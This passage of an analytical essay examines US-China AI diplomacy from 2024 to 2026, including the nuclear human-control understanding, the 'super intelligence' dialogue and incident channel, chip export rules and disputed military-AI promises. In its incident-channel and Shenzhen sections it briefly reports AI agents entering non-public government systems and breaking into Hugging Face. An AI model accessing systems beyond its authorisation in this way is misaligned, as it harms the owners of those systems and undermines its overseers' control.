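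In a subtler example, the United States used the same phrase for a shared aim and for a goal of national leadership. The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and his diplomats brought it into the UN resolution. In October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum that made it American policy to lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI. Biden's officials may have sincerely wanted both safety and leadership, but the phrase would have done little to reassure a Chinese analyst who read the memorandum.

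This does not prove that the summits had no effect, since nobody can observe what these leaders would have said without them. ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger political subject, so governments would probably have talked more about leadership anyway. The summits might have softened that language, but there is no sign that participants became more restrained than other countries.

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, but both have since dropped "safety" from the names. Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary gave it the additional task of ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. Both have continued to test advanced models.

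## What the United States and China have agreed and said

Two governments could agree on something exact, without the vagueness needed to get ninety to endorse a text. The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. Observers can compare what the presidents announced with what each government was doing in the same weeks, but the evidence is uneven. American officials publish their chip rules and argue about them in public, while China reveals much less about its armed forces and AI budgets.

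### The nuclear understanding of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and no second round followed.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. This is still their most precise agreement on AI, because it rules out one particular act. But outsiders cannot check whether either country is complying, and neither gave up much, since American policy already required a human decision and there is no public evidence that Xi wanted a machine to make it.

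The understanding had no visible effect on the rest of the rivalry. On 2 December the United States restricted sales of the advanced memory chips that AI systems need and added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to a trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of three materials used in chips and weapons. Little further cooperation on AI followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

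### The Beijing summit

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but not AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A few days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments.

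Anthropic had recently withheld its model Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it, which gave both governments a reason to worry about hackers. Keeping such models from criminals and terrorists is an attractive aim for rivals because neither has to give anything to the other. It could still burden China more, since several Chinese companies let anyone download their models and cannot take back copies that people have already made.

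Relations were otherwise poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists new American sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries, and a memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Beijing had also blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent.

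Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the two sides could improve the atmosphere by discussing disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings, and the governments have largely done so. This keeps quarrels about chips out of the dialogue, but it also excludes the subject on which each side's restraint would matter most to the other.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. Officials had discussed AI during trade talks the weekend before, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The White House published the results on 25 September. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents", according to the text reproduced in Tulsa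 Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

China's state news agency, Xinhua, listed the dialogue and the channel among eight outcomes of the visit, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. So both governments put the central points in writing, which they had not done in May.

The two countries described the purpose of the talks differently. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes Xi as saying that they may compete but "may cooperate even more", and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The second remark is a polite objection to American chip controls. On 28 September, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI for good and for all, and called for the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China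 calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Kratsios had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). For China, then, the talks could become the first part of an international system, but the White House wants them to remain a conversation between two governments.

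In his White House remarks, Xi also described economic rivalry as a race in which each country tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. This differs from the usual race rhetoric, in which one side loses. However, Xi was talking about the two economies in general, and his description suits a country that is behind in the most advanced AI.

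### The dispute over the name

The White House also wrote that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump added on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China did not confirm either statement. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson says that China respects the American choice and that the parties can keep talking to seek consensus as the technology changes, which suggests that they had not already agreed on the name. Chinese officials kept calling the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and the name was in dispute again when APEC negotiated the Shenzhen Outlook in November.

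Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Its fact sheet applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them. Officials could therefore interpret an "SI incident" as one involving any AI system or only the most powerful ones. They would probably not argue about this in a real emergency, but a government could use the ambiguity as an excuse not to report an embarrassing accident.

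The new name may also make American boasts sound more alarming abroad. Promising to win in AI could mean selling the most software, but promising to win in super intelligence sounds like planning to build something that outthinks everybody else, the plan that would most alarm a rival. Chinese newspaper readers may not know how Trump uses the term, though Chinese diplomats do.

### What the incident channel still lacks

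The American negotiators made the channel their priority. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either should do after an alert.

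Three specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA would draw the line in different places:

- Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
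- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants news of any incident that affects nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

The choice of threshold would determine how often the two governments called each other. OpenAI has reported that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, and that it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's test would have required a call to Beijing, while Chan's probably would not have. A low threshold would give officials practice and early warnings, but it would also require companies to disclose many failures to a foreign government. With a high threshold, the first call might come during a crisis, between officials who had never spoken to each other.

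Triolo points out that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to the government. A president cannot warn Beijing about an accident that a California laboratory has not reported. This is a useful feature of the plan, because a government would have to learn more about its own developers to run the channel well.

The two governments would also have to agree on what an alert means. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they have no common criteria for giving notice and no shared understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

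The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries adopt shared terms for AI risks, which would address part of this problem. Xiao has similarly called for a dialogue on terminology. CICIR's proposals do not bind the government, but a think tank so close to the security services is unlikely to promote a subject that officials consider off limits. Shared terms would be most useful if they included a threshold, because two governments could agree on a definition of "loss of control" and still disagree about whether a particular agent's behaviour was serious enough to report.

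Either government can refuse to answer a channel, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. The two governments have not said that either could use it to ask what a threatening speech meant, so it would not directly address race rhetoric.

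### A speech and a chip rule

On 10 November Bessent described the American plans to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Participants would compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that he also warned both countries against illusions about their differences and said they must reconcile competition with the responsibilities of leadership.

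The exchange on testing was the most promising item, because a race creates pressure to cut back on testing. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list it.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies cannot buy the best American chips, but they have been able to rent them through data centres in other countries. The new rule tries to stop this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives a company based in China more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance". An Nvidia H200, the best chip that China may buy under licence, rates just under 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them,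 which is very few by the standards of the leading AI companies.

The rule also requires licences for certain shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reported that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, so the American government seems to be targeting the development of powerful models more than ordinary Chinese business. The department scheduled the rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

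The timing of the new rule may have had more to do with Washington than with Beijing. American officials were under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it has complied with the law. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees had asked Congress to add four export-control measures to the annual defence bill. But one of the three, John Moolenaar, said the rule showed the Chinese Communist Party that "America is serious" about closing loopholes, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

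The Commerce Department said it wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also leading the AI talks with China, so Chinese officials could not easily dismiss the rule as the work of a department outside the talks. Bessent could in theory have offered to ease the controls in return for inspections, but the September fact sheet contains no such offer.

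Xi met Trump as planned, so the dialogue survived a serious dispute. That is one sign of a durable common goal, but a weak one here, because neither side had to give anything up to stay in the talks.

### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

At the APEC meeting on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, but that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to VOA. Xi told him that the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. According to the Chinese ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

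Back at the White House the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". In the same press conference he said, "But whoever wins SI wins. Remember that." (both quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump also told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He has therefore rejected global rules but accepted the idea of limited ones agreed with China. These positions are compatible, and his openness to limited rules leaves more room for a deal than his APEC speech suggested.

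After two rounds of agreement with China, Trump still spoke to Americans about winning the way he had before, though nobody had asked him to stop. He announced cooperation and a contest within minutes of each other and evidently saw no conflict between them.

Asked on CNBC how the United States could both limit military AI with China and win the race, Bessent called these two very different matters. On the race, he said, "We must stay ahead." The distinction is reasonable up to a point, because countries can compete hard and still want protection against accidents. But it fails if competing makes accidents more likely, for example by leading developers to rush testing.

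Bessent also said that any attack based on super intelligence comes from Chinese models, and that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend against them. He may have meant only deliberate attacks, but otherwise the claim is wrong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models. An official who tells the public that only the other country's AI is dangerous will find it harder to explain why his own government has to report accidents.

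It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Specialists had expected it around the APEC summit, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The two governments may therefore count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they promised. If officials met separately, they had published no results by late November.

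### The promise about military decisions

Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and he presented this as a major achievement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement would be much broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares Bessent's account with Xinhua's, in which Xi asks for joint efforts to keep AI under human control and does not mention military decisions.

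Bessent described the agreement in three ways during one interview. He first said that humans should take part in any military decision, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. Suppose a warship uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles, and its crew have ten seconds to react. The first version would require a sailor to take part in every decision to fire, while the third would let the computer fire without further approval once an admiral had ordered the ship into battle. Military planners would need to know which version the presidents meant.

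"Involved" is just as vague, since it could describe an officer who approves forty targets a minute without thinking about any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supports the principle but warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

Both armed forces have reasons to want a loose definition. Liao says the Chinese military has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American military AI and drones. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. Such a law would give China better evidence than a television interview, because a law would be harder for the government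 to abandon quietly.

The table compares the main commitments by how each government has recorded them.

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Written | Written | How anyone could check |
| A government dialogue on AI, May 2026 | Spoken, by Bessent | Spoken, by a ministry spokesperson | Topics and dates |
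| Talks on risks and benefits, and an incident channel, September 2026 | Written | Written | Staff, threshold and response to an alert |
| "Super intelligence" as the common name, September 2026 | Written | Respects the American choice | Which systems it covers |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Spoken, by Bessent as an expectation | Absent from the public summary | Which tests, and how much detail |
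| Humans take part in military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken, by Bessent | A general call for human control | The meaning of "involved" and "major" |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Spoken, by Trump | No specific mechanism | What they are |

The broadest promises are the least well recorded. American officers would have to learn what the president promised in Shenzhen from CNBC, and Chinese officers would find nothing about military decisions in Xinhua's report. A spoken promise can still be sincere, and leaders sometimes settle a principle before their officials draft the text.

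### How much the two governments share

Keeping AI under human control is the closest thing the two countries have to a common goal. Xi has asked for it repeatedly, and Bessent speaks of keeping human judgement in command. It would become a common goal if it required each country to do something specific for the other's sake, such as completing a fixed period of testing or limiting the training of certain models, but so far it requires neither. Both sides have also rejected a general slowdown, Trump because he fears losing the lead and the *Global Times* because it sees Amodei's plan as a way to hold China back.

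A narrow shared interest in avoiding accidents fits the evidence better. Apart from the name, everything the two governments have put in writing concerns dangers that neither wants, or discussions of those dangers. Neither country gains from a computer that starts a nuclear war or from a stray AI agent that the other mistakes for an attack. Each needs the other to prevent such accidents, because a warning system with one member is useless. On this one point the talks meet the definition of a common goal, but that goal is limited to handling AI's failures and does not address the pace of development.

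Rivals can build lasting arrangements on such an interest. While Trump was in Shenzhen, American and Chinese officers were meeting in Shanghai about safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two militaries have written rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and they review compliance each year. Another military group had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. These arrangements have not ended the contest in the western Pacific. The AI channel has no comparable rules or reviews yet.

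Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. If he is right, the two countries would keep competing, with a telephone line between them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also has modest hopes and would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sisson thinks even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

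The Cold War supports both views. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years afterward. In the same period, the two governments negotiated their first limits on missiles. The hotline caused neither, but it shows that a government can want both to avoid an accident and to win.

How the two governments use the channel will be better evidence of their intentions than their announcements. A government that reports one of its own accidents admits that a laboratory lost control of a system and may reveal what that system can do. A government racing in secret would prefer to stay silent, so voluntarily reporting an accident the other side had not noticed would be credible evidence that a government was not doing so. Before such reports were possible, each country would have to require its own laboratories to disclose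 serious incidents, and the other could see whether it had passed that law.
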